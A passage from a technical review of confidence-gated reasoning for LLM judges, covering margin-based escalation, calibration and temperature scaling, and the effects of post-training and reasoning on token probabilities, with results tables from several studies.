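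- *Stated confidence* was a number from 0 to 1 that the model wrote after its answer.

They used a tenth of the questions to choose each threshold, picking the one that led to the fewest generated tokens while staying within one percentage point of the accuracy of always reasoning. They then applied it to the remaining questions and repeated the procedure with 100 random splits. The table shows the share of questions that each gate sent to reasoning and the average number of tokens it saved per question.

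| Signal | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 68.1%, 65 saved | 100%, 0 saved | 100%, 0 saved |
| Perplexity | 70.6%, 66 saved | 100%, 0 saved | 100%, 0 saved |
| P(True) | 95.5%, 15 saved | 73.8%, 171 saved | 90.8%, 87 saved |
| Stated confidence | 99.2%, 1 saved | 98.9%, 4 saved | 100%, 0 saved |
| Oracle | 45.9%, 187 saved | 32.2%, 447 saved | 42.2%, 564 saved |
| Never reasoning | 0%, 483 saved | 0%, 879 saved | 0%, 1,265 saved |

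GPT-OSS-20B was right 54.1% of the time when it answered directly and 79.9% when it reasoned first. Sending only the 68.1% of questions with the lowest margins to reasoning gave 79.1% accuracy. Sending the same share at random would have given 71.7%, so selecting by margin worked much better than chance.

The gate skipped reasoning on 31.9% of the questions but reduced token use by only 65 of 483 tokens per question, or 13%. The skipped questions, which had high margins, would therefore have needed only about 204 tokens of reasoning each, compared with about 614 for the questions sent to reasoning. Random escalation that generated as many tokens as the gate would have scored 76.4%, which reduces the margin's advantage from 7.4 points to 2.7.

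No signal worked well on all three models. P(True) was the best signal on both Qwen3 models but almost useless on GPT-OSS-20B. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than twelve methods of switching between direct and reasoned answers, and likewise found that the preferred strategy varied with model size and task. A developer who changes the model should therefore choose the signal again.

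### Why the margin saved nothing on Qwen3

On both Qwen3 models, the margin and perplexity scores fell within a narrow range. When many answers have nearly the same score, a threshold has to accept all of them or none. Suppose 60% of questions share the top score, and the model gets 85% of them right directly and 95% with reasoning. Accepting all of those direct answers would lower overall accuracy by six points, which breaks the one-point limit, so the only permitted threshold sends every question to reasoning.

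On Qwen3-32B, using the margin to choose which questions to send to reasoning beat choosing at random when the budget covered only a small share of questions. The margin could identify some of the least certain answers, but it could not distinguish among the large group with the highest scores.

The sampling settings may have caused part of the collapse. Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B with its probabilities unaltered, but they ran the Qwen3 models at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the probabilities, and with a filter that keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 0.95. If they computed the margin after these steps, any answer whose leading token reached 0.95 would have a margin of exactly 1. With two options, that would happen to every answer with an original confidence above about 0.85. A developer can avoid the problem by reading the log-probabilities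 before the software applies any sampling settings.

Model size does not explain where the margin worked. It failed on both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B but worked on GPT-OSS-20B, which is smaller than Qwen3-32B. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that gating works better on larger models because their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more reliably. The P(True) results fit that explanation, since P(True) saved more on Qwen3-32B than on Qwen3-8B.

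### Results by task and by outcome

Gates saved the most tokens on common sense, general knowledge and the mystery stories. On three of these sets, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B could match the accuracy of always reasoning with 30% to 50% fewer tokens. These figures come from curves drawn over the test questions, so a developer would need to know the best signal and budget for each task in advance to get the same savings. On GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics set, direct answers were so often wrong that even the oracle sent most questions to reasoning. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, the oracle could have saved much more than the real gates, which were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

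Differences between tasks can inflate the result for the whole collection, just as they can inflate a pooled AUROC. They probably account for part of the 2.7-point advantage, but not all of it, because there are also gains on individual sets.

The next table sorts the questions by what the gate did, using the best signal for each model.

| Outcome | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
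| Accepted a right direct answer | 27.2% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Accepted a wrong answer that reasoning would have repaired | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Reasoned and repaired a wrong answer | 29.9% | 18.8% | 24.7% |
| Reasoned although the direct answer was right | 26.5% | 44.4% | 50.8% |
| Both answers wrong | 15.0% | 12.1% | 16.2% |

The gates missed very few repairs, but only by triggering reasoning on many questions that the model had already answered correctly. Most of that reasoning was wasted, and some of it turned right answers wrong. On GPT-OSS-20B, the oracle beat constant reasoning by 5.1 points, so reasoning turned 5.1% of all answers from right to wrong. The gate's accuracy implies that it prevented only about a tenth of these errors. The rest are in the fourth row of the table, among the right answers that the gate sent to reasoning.

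Lewis-Lim and colleagues also simulated questions arriving one at a time, so that the full range of scores is not known in advance. After each question, they reset the threshold to a fixed percentile of the scores so far. GPT-OSS-20B performed much as before, but the margin and perplexity results on the Qwen3 models varied more from run to run. This would be expected if many answers have nearly tied scores, because a small change in the threshold then moves many of them across it.

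### A reward model trained to give both verdicts

A developer can also train a judge to give both direct and reasoned verdicts. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 20,000 pairs of answers. They first trained each model to output the letter of the better answer as its first token, penalizing probability on any other token. They then trained its reasoning with reinforcement learning. Adding the word "tie" to the end of the prompt makes the model skip the direct verdict and reason.

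Their gate uses two signals from the direct verdict. *Intuition confidence* is the difference between the plain probabilities of the two letters:

$$C^I = |p(A) - p(B)|$$

*Token confidence* measures how little probability leaks to other tokens. It averages the negative log-probability of the $k$ most likely tokens other than "A" and "B", with $k = 20$:

$$C^T = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in \text{top } k} -\log p(t)$$

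A high $C^T$ means that even the most likely of the other tokens have tiny probabilities. According to the paper, the model reasons only when both signals are low:

$$C^I < \tau_I \quad \text{and} \quad C^T < \tau_T$$

Each threshold is the average value of its signal on the training pairs that the model judged correctly. For the 8-billion-parameter model, $\tau_I$ was 0.642 and $\tau_T$ was 15.1. If the two letters together have all the probability, a difference of 0.642 corresponds to a confidence of 0.82 and a log-probability margin of 1.52.

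The results do not seem to fit this rule. With the same thresholds, a gate that escalates only when both signals are low can never escalate more cases than a gate that uses one signal, so it should save at least as many tokens. But the joint gate saved fewer tokens than either single-signal gate on every benchmark. This would happen if the joint gate escalated whenever either signal was low. It could also happen if the single-signal gates used different thresholds. A developer who copies the method should try both versions of the rule.

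Averaged over three benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.6 with direct verdicts, 84.2 when it always reasoned and 84.3 with the joint gate, which used 22.5% fewer tokens than always reasoning. Wu and colleagues report no random baseline, but we can calculate one from their scores. In the table, "gain" is the score advantage over sending randomly chosen cases to reasoning while generating the same number of tokens.

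| Benchmark | Direct | Reasoned | Joint gate | Saved | Gain | $C^I$ alone | Saved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39% | 1.8 | 91.6 | 58% | 2.2 |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22% | 1.4 | 87.2 | 37% | 1.9 |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6% | 1.0 | 73.4 | 29% | 3.1 |

The savings shrank as the benchmarks got harder, because the gate accepted 44% of direct verdicts on RewardBench but only 10% on JudgeBench. Gating on the probability difference alone beat random escalation by more than the joint gate did on all three benchmarks. Its average accuracy was a quarter of a point lower than the joint gate's, but it saved 41% of tokens instead of 22.5%, so many developers would prefer it. The apparent improvement over reasoning on every case in JudgeBench is too small to count as evidence, since for the joint gate it amounts to four verdicts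 out of 700.

Wu and colleagues emphasize that the joint gate caught 95.8% of the direct errors that reasoning could repair. The gate escalated 61% of all cases, and escalating the same share at random would have caught about 61% of those errors. Of the 8,945 verdicts the gate escalated, reasoning repaired 1,459, or about one in six.

The gate's escalation rates by subject did not match where reasoning helped. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, reasoning lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.6% to 58.0%, yet the gate escalated 91% of those questions. The larger model gained nothing from reasoning on the same questions (62.6% without it, 61.9% with it), and its gate escalated 97%. On coding questions, where reasoning raised the larger model's accuracy from 67.9% to 81.0%, its gate escalated only 71%.

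An oracle would have scored 98.9% on RewardBench and 90.3% on JudgeBench, according to the paper's comparison of direct and reasoned verdicts. These ceilings may be too high. That comparison shows 671 repairable errors on RewardBench, but the paper's breakdown of the gate's decisions shows 436, which would put the RewardBench ceiling at about 95%.

### How training changes the gain from reasoning

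The gap between a judge's direct and reasoned verdicts depends partly on how it was trained to reason. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to output a verdict letter, reconsider, and output a final letter. During reinforcement learning, they forced the initial letter to be "A" in one copy of each example and "B" in the other, so that the model would learn to correct a wrong start. They rewarded only the final verdict. Their gate sends a case to reasoning when the log-probability margin is below 5, equivalent to a confidence below 0.993.

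CAMEL's average score over the same three benchmarks was 76.8 with direct verdicts, 82.9 with constant reflection and 81.1 with the gate. Reflection corrected more verdicts than it spoiled, for a net gain of 77 on RewardBench and 1,233 on RM-Bench. The main results do not include a baseline that picks cases at random, so they do not show how much of the gate's improvement came from choosing the right cases.

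Zhu and colleagues also trained a comparison model with reinforcement learning but without the forced initial letters. On RM-Bench, that model scored 83.5 with direct verdicts and 84.0 with reasoning, whereas CAMEL went from 74.8 to 84.2. Better training of direct verdicts therefore achieved most of the gain that CAMEL got from reasoning on RM-Bench. On RewardBench, reasoning lowered the comparison model's score from 91.2 to 90.0. Reasoning helped it much only on JudgeBench, where its score rose from 62.9 to 74.2. Before using reasoning on every low-margin case, a developer who can train the judge should check whether training its direct verdicts would fix the same errors.

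### One untrained model in two modes

Ding and colleagues ran the cleanest of these tests, because they used the same model and weights throughout. They gave Qwen3.5-27B 8,359 decisions with up to 16 options each, and read the probabilities of the option letters before and after the model reasoned. They averaged the pre-reasoning probabilities over different orders of the options. Using separate labelled decisions, they chose a threshold for sending cases to reasoning that would keep the score within one point of reasoning on every case.

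The target for the gate, set before the experiment, was to stay within 1.5 points of the accuracy of constant reasoning while escalating at most half of the decisions. The gate met the accuracy target, scoring 81.6% against 82.7% for constant reasoning, but it escalated 62.4% of the decisions and used 81% as many tokens as constant reasoning. It also missed the escalation target on the three other Qwen models tested, escalating between 60.6% and 75.1% of the decisions.

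The direct verdicts the gate used were right on 64.2% of decisions. Random escalation would have scored 75.7% with the same number of escalations and about 79.3% with the same number of tokens. The gate's advantage over random escalation at equal tokens was 2.3 points, close to the 2.7 points on GPT-OSS-20B.

Reasoning corrected 1,971 wrong single-read direct answers and made 260 right ones wrong, but the balance varied greatly by task. On decisions that take several steps, such as comparing dates or counting under conditions, it corrected 1,212 answers and made 70 wrong. On routine decisions, such as sorting customer requests, it corrected 183 and made 99 wrong. The gate's escalations only partly matched where reasoning helped. It escalated 99.7% of the multi-step arithmetic problems, where accuracy rose from 37.5% to 100%, but also 97.8% of the chess puzzles, where accuracy rose only from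 40.4% to 45.8%. The model's low confidence on chess was justified, but reasoning often failed to find the best move within 4,096 tokens.

The same experiment shows that a signal that is worse at detecting errors overall can still be better at finding the ones that reasoning repairs. As an alternative to confidence, Ding and colleagues asked the model whether each decision could be made at a glance. Its answer separated right direct verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.803 for confidence. Across all budgets, however, the question scored 0.491 and confidence 0.436 on a scale where random escalation is 0 and the oracle is 1, so choosing between the two gates by AUROC would have selected the worse one.

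### Gains on escalated and accepted cases

The studies that escalate within one model let us check directly whether reasoning helps low-margin cases more than others. The table applies the formulas above to their published scores.

| Model and test | Share escalated | Gain on escalated cases (points) | Gain on accepted cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, seven question sets | 68.1% | 36.7 | 2.5 |
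| Qwen3.5-27B, 8,359 decisions | 62.4% | 27.9 | 2.9 |
| Fast-Slow 8B, RewardBench | 55.7% | 8.1 | −0.2 |
| Fast-Slow 8B, RM-Bench | 64.6% | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| Fast-Slow 8B, JudgeBench | 90.3% | 8.7 | −5.9 |

In every row, reasoning helped the escalated cases much more than the accepted ones. The −5.9 figure comes from fewer than 70 accepted verdicts and could easily be chance, but the other differences are large. In the first two rows, the researchers chose thresholds that kept the total loss within one point on separate labelled data, so a small gain on the accepted cases is expected. It is more informative that the gates could accept about a third of the cases while losing about one point in total, even though reasoning gained 18 to 26 points on average.

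So low-confidence cases, as a group, benefit more from reasoning, at least on these models. But the group is large, and the chess puzzles and knowledge questions show that many cases in it have little or nothing to gain. The Qwen3 results show that on some models the margin cannot separate the cases that benefit more from the rest.

### Escalating from a small model to a reasoning model

In many systems the direct verdict comes from a small model that cannot reason. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested this arrangement on the video game Doom. Each small model read a text description of the player's situation and chose a command, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. A rule-based program supplied the correct answers to 600 such questions from 42 games. Bailo then sent the least confident 30% of each small model's decisions to Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model that reasoned before choosing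 and was right 69% of the time on its own.

| Small model | Direct accuracy | AUROC, all questions | AUROC within each kind of situation | Accuracy with 30% escalated | Gain over random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.89 | 0.52 | 75% | 15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 67% | 5 |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 0.74 | 62% | −1 |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 0.77 | 60% | −2 |

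The four models were about equally accurate, but confidence was useful for escalation in only some of them. Across nine small models, each tested with two orderings of the options, the rank correlation between a model's AUROC and its gain over random escalation was 0.87. The two results from each model are not independent, so they provide less evidence than 18 independent pairs would.

The base version of Laya had the best overall AUROC, but within each kind of situation, such as exits or decisions about items, its confidence predicted errors no better than chance. It got 98% of the fights right and none of the exits, and its confidence was high on fights and low on exits. Kev 9B and Strands Decider had the opposite pattern. Their confidence ranked answers fairly well within each kind of situation, but escalating their low-confidence answers worked no better than escalating at random.

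The more useful pattern depends on the workload. Laya's confidence worked because its accuracy differed so much between situations, and because Bailo's questions included equal numbers of all four. A judge that handles only one kind of case would need confidence that ranks verdicts within that kind. The developer should therefore measure both AUROCs on the cases the judge will receive.

Laya's 15-point gain is also optimistic, because Bailo picked the model and the 30% rate using the same questions that measured the gain. When Bailo picked both on half the games and tested them on the other half, the gain averaged 13 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 18. The gain fell to 8 points when the small models saw their options in random order. In the original order, the correct option came first in 41% of the questions, which had raised some models' accuracy and AUROC.

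Bailo's correlation seems to contradict Ding and colleagues' finding that the signal with the lower AUROC made the better gate, but the two studies compared different things. Bailo compared different small models that all escalated to the same reasoning model, which did well on many of the cases that were hard for them. Ding and colleagues compared two signals for the same model, so the errors that reasoning could correct were the same for both. AUROC is a good guide to which gate is better when reasoning can correct most low-confidence errors, but a poor one when it can't correct many of them, as with the chess puzzles.

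### A stronger model or more reasoning

When a gate passes cases from a small model to a larger one that reasons, the improvement can come from the larger model, the reasoning, or both. Bailo separated the two by also running Qwen3.6 without reasoning. Laya alone answered 56% of the questions correctly. Sending 30% of them to Qwen3.6 raised accuracy to 64% without reasoning and 75% with it. The gain over random escalation was 7 points without reasoning and 15 with it, so reasoning accounted for about half of the 15-point gain.

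The large gain without reasoning is surprising, because Qwen3.6 alone was then right on only 58% of the questions, barely more than Laya. It helped by correctly answering many of the questions that Laya got wrong. Even Gemma 4, which at 50% was less accurate than Laya, raised accuracy to 67% when it reasoned on the 30% of decisions where Laya was least confident. In an audit of research on decision models, *Typed Decision Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the benefit of escalation depends on how much the two stages' errors complement each other.

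A gate can beat random escalation without any written reasoning if it sends cases to a larger model. *JevCascade* (2026) escalates from a small decision model to a larger one of the same family, which also answers in a single pass. On five additional data sets, the gate for the Kev family beat random escalation by 2.0 to 7.2 points. The gate for another model did not beat random escalation on every data set. Gains over random escalation are therefore evidence that low-margin cases need reasoning only if the experiment holds the model fixed or tests the larger model both with and without reasoning.

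Li and colleagues' comparison of JEV and GPT-6 does neither, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement GPT-6 would have achieved with a direct verdict. If GPT-6 would have achieved most of it that way, a developer could get nearly the same accuracy without paying for reasoning tokens.

Experiments within one model avoid this problem, but those by Lewis-Lim et al. and Ding et al. show only what reasoning adds to models that can answer with or without it. Their results cannot be used to predict what a small decision model would gain from a stronger judge, whose knowledge and typical errors may be quite different. The experiments with trained reward models compare the two modes with the same weights, but CAMEL's results on RM-Bench suggest that the training itself can widen the gap between the modes.

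A developer can choose between these designs by comparing the small model's direct verdicts, the larger model's direct verdicts and the larger model's reasoned verdicts on a few hundred labelled low-margin cases. If the small model can reason too, the comparison can include its reasoned verdicts.

As a further control in its live games, Bailo let the reasoning model take over the player's commands when the gate opened in some games, and used a fixed instruction to explore in others. With one of the Laya models as the player, both versions covered the same amount of the map on average, and no game reached the exit. The player died about twice as often with the fixed instruction, although with three games per version that difference could be chance. Much of what looked like a benefit of reasoning came from interrupting the small model when it was stuck. For a judge, reasoning on low-margin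 cases should also have to outperform a fixed action, such as always answering "unsafe" in a content filter.

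## When the margin must be a calibrated probability

A gate that escalates the least confident 30% of the cases in one task depends only on how the cases rank by confidence. Any formula that keeps that ranking gives the same gate, even if its values are meaningless as probabilities. *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) took the average log-probability of the first reasoning step that Qwen2.5-7B wrote on each of 300 mathematics problems, and converted it to a confidence in several ways. One formula put all 300 problems between 0.802 and 0.818, and another put them between 0.475 and 0.500, but both ranked the problems identically. The second had the lower calibration error (0.133 against 0.186) only because the model solved 63% of the problems, and 0.49 is closer to 0.63 than 0.81 is.

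The confidence values start to matter when a developer applies one threshold to several tasks, because the same confidence then has to correspond to the same error rate in each. On RM-Bench, JEV's error rate at a confidence of 0.90 to 0.95 rose from 5% to 17% when the worse answer was the more elaborate one, whereas a calibrated judge's would stay between 5% and 10%. Above a threshold of 0.9, even a calibrated judge's error rate would vary between tasks, because some tasks have more verdicts near 0.99 and others more near 0.91, but it would not exceed 10%.

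Confidence values must also be calibrated when errors have a price, because Chow's rule depends on true probabilities. If a wrong verdict costs $5 and a human check, which is always right, costs 50 cents, the rule is to check whenever confidence is below 0.9. But if the judge's verdicts at 0.95 confidence are right only 80% of the time, skipping the check saves 50 cents per verdict at an expected loss of $1.

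The same goes for a promised error rate. If confidence is calibrated, the expected error rate among accepted verdicts is the average of 1 − c over those verdicts, so an operator can forecast it without labels. A developer with labelled cases can instead measure the error rate at a given threshold directly, without calibration, but the measurement applies only to the workload it came from.

A calibrated probability does not show whether a case is worth escalating. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, give the example of a Van Gogh painting of a river at night, for which a model predicts "contentment" and "sadness" with equal probability. The prediction is calibrated whether half the viewers feel content and half feel sad, or every viewer is torn between the two. A judge of chatbot answers can face the same ambiguity. More evidence or reasoning might help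 when each rater finds two answers hard to tell apart. But if raters firmly prefer different answers, the judge needs to know whose preference counts, which it cannot learn by reasoning further about the answers.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects confidence with a single number, $T$, which divides the margin:

$$c_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|m|/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers every confidence, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. A margin of 3 corresponds to a confidence of 0.953, which passes a threshold of 0.9. With $T = 2$, the confidence falls to 0.818, so the gate escalates the case. With two labels, temperature scaling does not change the order of the cases, so on a single task the developer could get the same gate by raising the margin threshold from 2.20 to 4.39 instead. Temperature scaling is useful when the developer needs the probability itself, as in the calculations above.

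The developer chooses $T$ to minimize the average negative log-likelihood over labelled cases. For each case, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the correct label. At a margin of 3, scaling with $T = 2$ raises this loss from 0.05 to 0.20 for a right verdict and lowers it from 3.05 to 1.70 for a wrong one. $T = 2$ therefore fits better than no scaling if more than about 10% of the verdicts at that margin are wrong. A few confident errors or wrong labels can have a large effect on the fit.

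A single temperature $T$ cannot correct every kind of miscalibration. Li and colleagues report that on HaluEval, JEV accepted 94.4% of the correct answers and caught 80.1% of the hallucinated ones. With equal numbers of each, JEV was right on about 93% of its "hallucinated" verdicts and 83% of its "supported" verdicts. If the two kinds of verdict have similar margins, no single $T$ can calibrate both. The developer can fit a separate temperature for each verdict, but that may change how the cases rank by confidence.

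With three or more labels, even a single temperature can change how cases rank by confidence. For example, a case with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has higher confidence than one with 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. With $T = 0.5$, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them, the first has a confidence of 0.51 and the second 0.57.

Rounding is another obstacle. A confidence reported as exactly 1 has an infinite margin, which stays infinite after division by any $T$. The software has to replace the 1 with a slightly smaller number, and the choice of number affects the result. With $T = 4.45$, a confidence of 0.999999 becomes 0.957, while 0.9999 becomes 0.888.

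Li and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for JEV on each of three benchmarks and tested each one on other items from the same benchmark. Lower negative log-likelihood is better.

| Benchmark | Fitted $T$ | Scaled confidence at a margin of 3 | Negative log-likelihood before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.65 | 0.990 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| JudgeBench | 2.15 | 0.801 | 0.449 | 0.475 |
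| HaluEval | 4.45 | 0.662 | 0.496 | 0.304 |

The fitted temperatures adjust the probabilities in different directions, so no single temperature would suit all three benchmarks. Two of the three made the probabilities worse on new items from their own benchmark. The fitting samples were small, with about 64 pairs from RewardBench and 32 items from each of the others. At JEV's usual accuracy, 64 RewardBench pairs contain about five errors, and the margins of those five largely determine $T$.

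Even the improvement on HaluEval is doubtful. Some of the benchmark's labels are wrong, so some correct, confident verdicts are counted as errors, and a high temperature reduces the penalty for them. Fitting the temperature may have made JEV's confidence better at predicting whether a verdict matches the label but worse at predicting whether it is correct.

Label errors also reversed a comparison between judges. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better. With the supplied labels, JEV scored 0.196 on HaluEval and GPT-6 0.213. On the 240 answers that a human reviewed, with the labels corrected, JEV scored 0.062 and GPT-6 0.032. Any label check therefore has to come before the fitting.

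### How post-training changes token probabilities

Developers usually fit a temperature to a model whose training has already distorted its probabilities. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models' answer-letter probabilities were well calibrated, but this finding applies mainly to base models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 became the standard reference for the loss of calibration in post-training.

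More recent models show the same loss. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. They also ran the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks text as the user's or the model's.

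| Version | Average accuracy | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training itself caused most of the damage to calibration, and the template added a little. The effect varied widely. Calibration error rose from 0.040 to 0.137 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. That Gemma model was right on 58% of the questions, so giving every answer a probability of 1 would also produce an error of 0.42.

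The template has a larger effect when a model evaluates an answer already in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model whether a given answer was true, placing the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's. The probability of "true" was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the model's turn. Someone using a model to check its own output can reduce this bias by putting the output in the user's message.

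Reward design explains part of the overconfidence. Suppose a model can tell from a question only that A is correct 70% of the time and B 30%. If it answers A with probability $q$ and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Training with this reward pushes the model towards certainty on a question where it should be 70% sure. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the expected reward is

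$$0.7\log q + 0.3\log(1-q)$$

which is highest at $q = 0.7$. A reward that is highest when the stated probability equals the true one is called a proper scoring rule.

Li, Song and colleagues trained models with both kinds of reward to predict how people answer survey questions. They compared the predicted and actual distributions of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. For Qwen3.5-4B, the divergence was 0.060 before training, 0.036 after training with a logarithmic score and 0.182 after training with a reward for matching individual answers.

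*The Alignment Paradox (2026)* followed Mistral and Llama models through successive stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The margin at the first output token grew at each stage, and the last two stages multiplied the number of confident errors by as much as 13.7. A temperature or threshold set on one release of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, even if accuracy hardly changes.

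Post-training can also improve calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback (2025)* uses the model's token-level confidence gaps as a reward and reports better calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice tests with no loss of accuracy. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation (2026)*, ordinary post-training damages calibration because developers optimize for accuracy and seldom measure anything else. Many benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

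### Why confidence changes its meaning after reasoning

The margin on a direct verdict reflects how strongly the case itself favours one label. After reasoning, the model reads its own argument as well as the case, and the argument usually ends in a conclusion. Let $x$ be the case and $r$ a piece of reasoning that the model might write. The probability that the model's reasoned verdict will be A is

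$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(A \mid x, r)$$

The verdict token gives only $P(A \mid x, r)$, the probability of A given the one argument $r$ that the model wrote. Suppose 60% of the arguments it might write conclude A and 40% conclude B, and each conclusion makes the matching letter 99.9% likely. The matching letter then has a probability of 0.999 in every run, although a new run would often give the opposite verdict. Sampling several arguments and counting the verdicts for each letter would show the 60–40 split.

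Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured both signals in models that answer questions about images. For each signal they computed the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Agreement was the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's results without and with step-by-step reasoning.

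| Test | Accuracy | Ranking by token probability | Ranking by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 63.6%, 70.4% | 0.432, 0.219 | 0.345, 0.684 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert questions) | 38.1%, 46.0% | 0.450, 0.123 | 0.107, 0.434 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 55.9%, 52.1% | 0.525, 0.241 | 0.436, 0.478 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (naming breeds) | 79.3%, 76.2% | 0.710, 0.231 | 0.525, 0.264 |

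Token probability became a worse guide to errors on all four tests, including the two where reasoning made the model more accurate. Agreement improved on three of the four. Temperature scaling cannot undo this loss, because it does not reorder two-label cases. On MathVista, token probability was an even worse guide for a version of the model trained to reason, with a score of 0.011, although that model's accuracy was 80.3%.

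To test whether the stated conclusion was responsible, Welch and colleagues masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recomputed the answer's probability. On 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the reasoning named the answer, the ranking score was 0.498 without reasoning, 0.141 with it and 0.475 with the answer masked. Masking the same number of random tokens raised the score only to 0.210. The length of the reasoning was not the cause, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence. The evidence is less clear for mathematics, because masking random tokens on MathVista also harmed the ranking, probably by removing numbers that the argument needed.

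Stated confidence, which the model writes as a number, can behave differently again. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, two reasoning models from early 2025, for an answer and a confidence at three levels of reasoning effort. On the graduate science questions of GPQA, raising effort from low to high increased average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered calibration error by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little and calibration error rose by more.

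Both results fit models that state high confidence whatever the question. If confidence stays near 90% while accuracy rises towards it, the calibration error falls, even if the model has become no better at recognizing its mistakes. On SimpleQA, reasoning could not supply the missing facts, so the additional confidence was unwarranted. Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

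In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for its confidence on 47 trick questions, using four prompts that called for increasing amounts of reasoning. They report calibration errors of 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015, so the error was lowest with the most reasoning. They argue that calibration first improves and then deteriorates as a model reasons for longer, because the model commits early to a hypothesis and then accumulates arguments for it, but their data do not support this.

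Those figures are also impossible given the others in the paper. The calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, which was 0.493 without reasoning and 0.245 with the most reasoning. If the gaps are right, overconfidence halved. Only 574 of the 1,368 responses were usable trick-question answers, and models may have been less likely to give a usable answer when they were unsure.

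*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts (2025)* found that base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. The study measured confidence by agreement, or how often sampled answers had the same meaning. Such a measure could plausibly produce underconfidence. If 60% of a model's attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the rest give various wrong answers, the most common answer is right, but the measured confidence is only 60%.

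These findings do not conflict if the measures of confidence are treated as separate quantities. A verdict token's probability after reasoning mostly reflects how clearly the argument states its conclusion. Agreement reflects how often different arguments reach the same conclusion. A stated confidence is generated text. Each measure needs its own threshold and calibration, and a threshold set on direct margins cannot be reused for any of them.

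### When reasoning hides an error from the gate

The change in meaning affects any system that has another stage after reasoning, such as a small model that reasons about a case and then either answers or passes it to a larger model. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, studied this arrangement with a 7-billion-parameter model on a local device and a 14-billion-parameter model in the cloud. The local model reasoned and wrote an answer, and the gate sent the case to the cloud model if the answer's average negative log-probability per token exceeded a threshold.

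On GSM8K problems that the local model eventually got wrong, the average of this uncertainty score fell from above the threshold to below it as the model reasoned. The gate would therefore have escalated an error with the average score early on but accepted it at the end. Across all problems, the gate also escalated less often when the fixed limit on reasoning was higher. With the threshold unchanged, it escalated 19.0% of problems after 48 tokens of reasoning, 15.9% after 80 and 14.4% after about 110.

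The proposed remedy is a small classifier that reads the network's activations and stops the reasoning once the answer has settled. This cut the average reasoning on GSM8K from 173 tokens to 18. The gate then escalated 25.5% of problems instead of 8.2%, and the system solved 89.0% instead of 86.4%. The local model alone solved 85.2% in both cases, so every 100 escalations added about 15 correct answers with or without early stopping.

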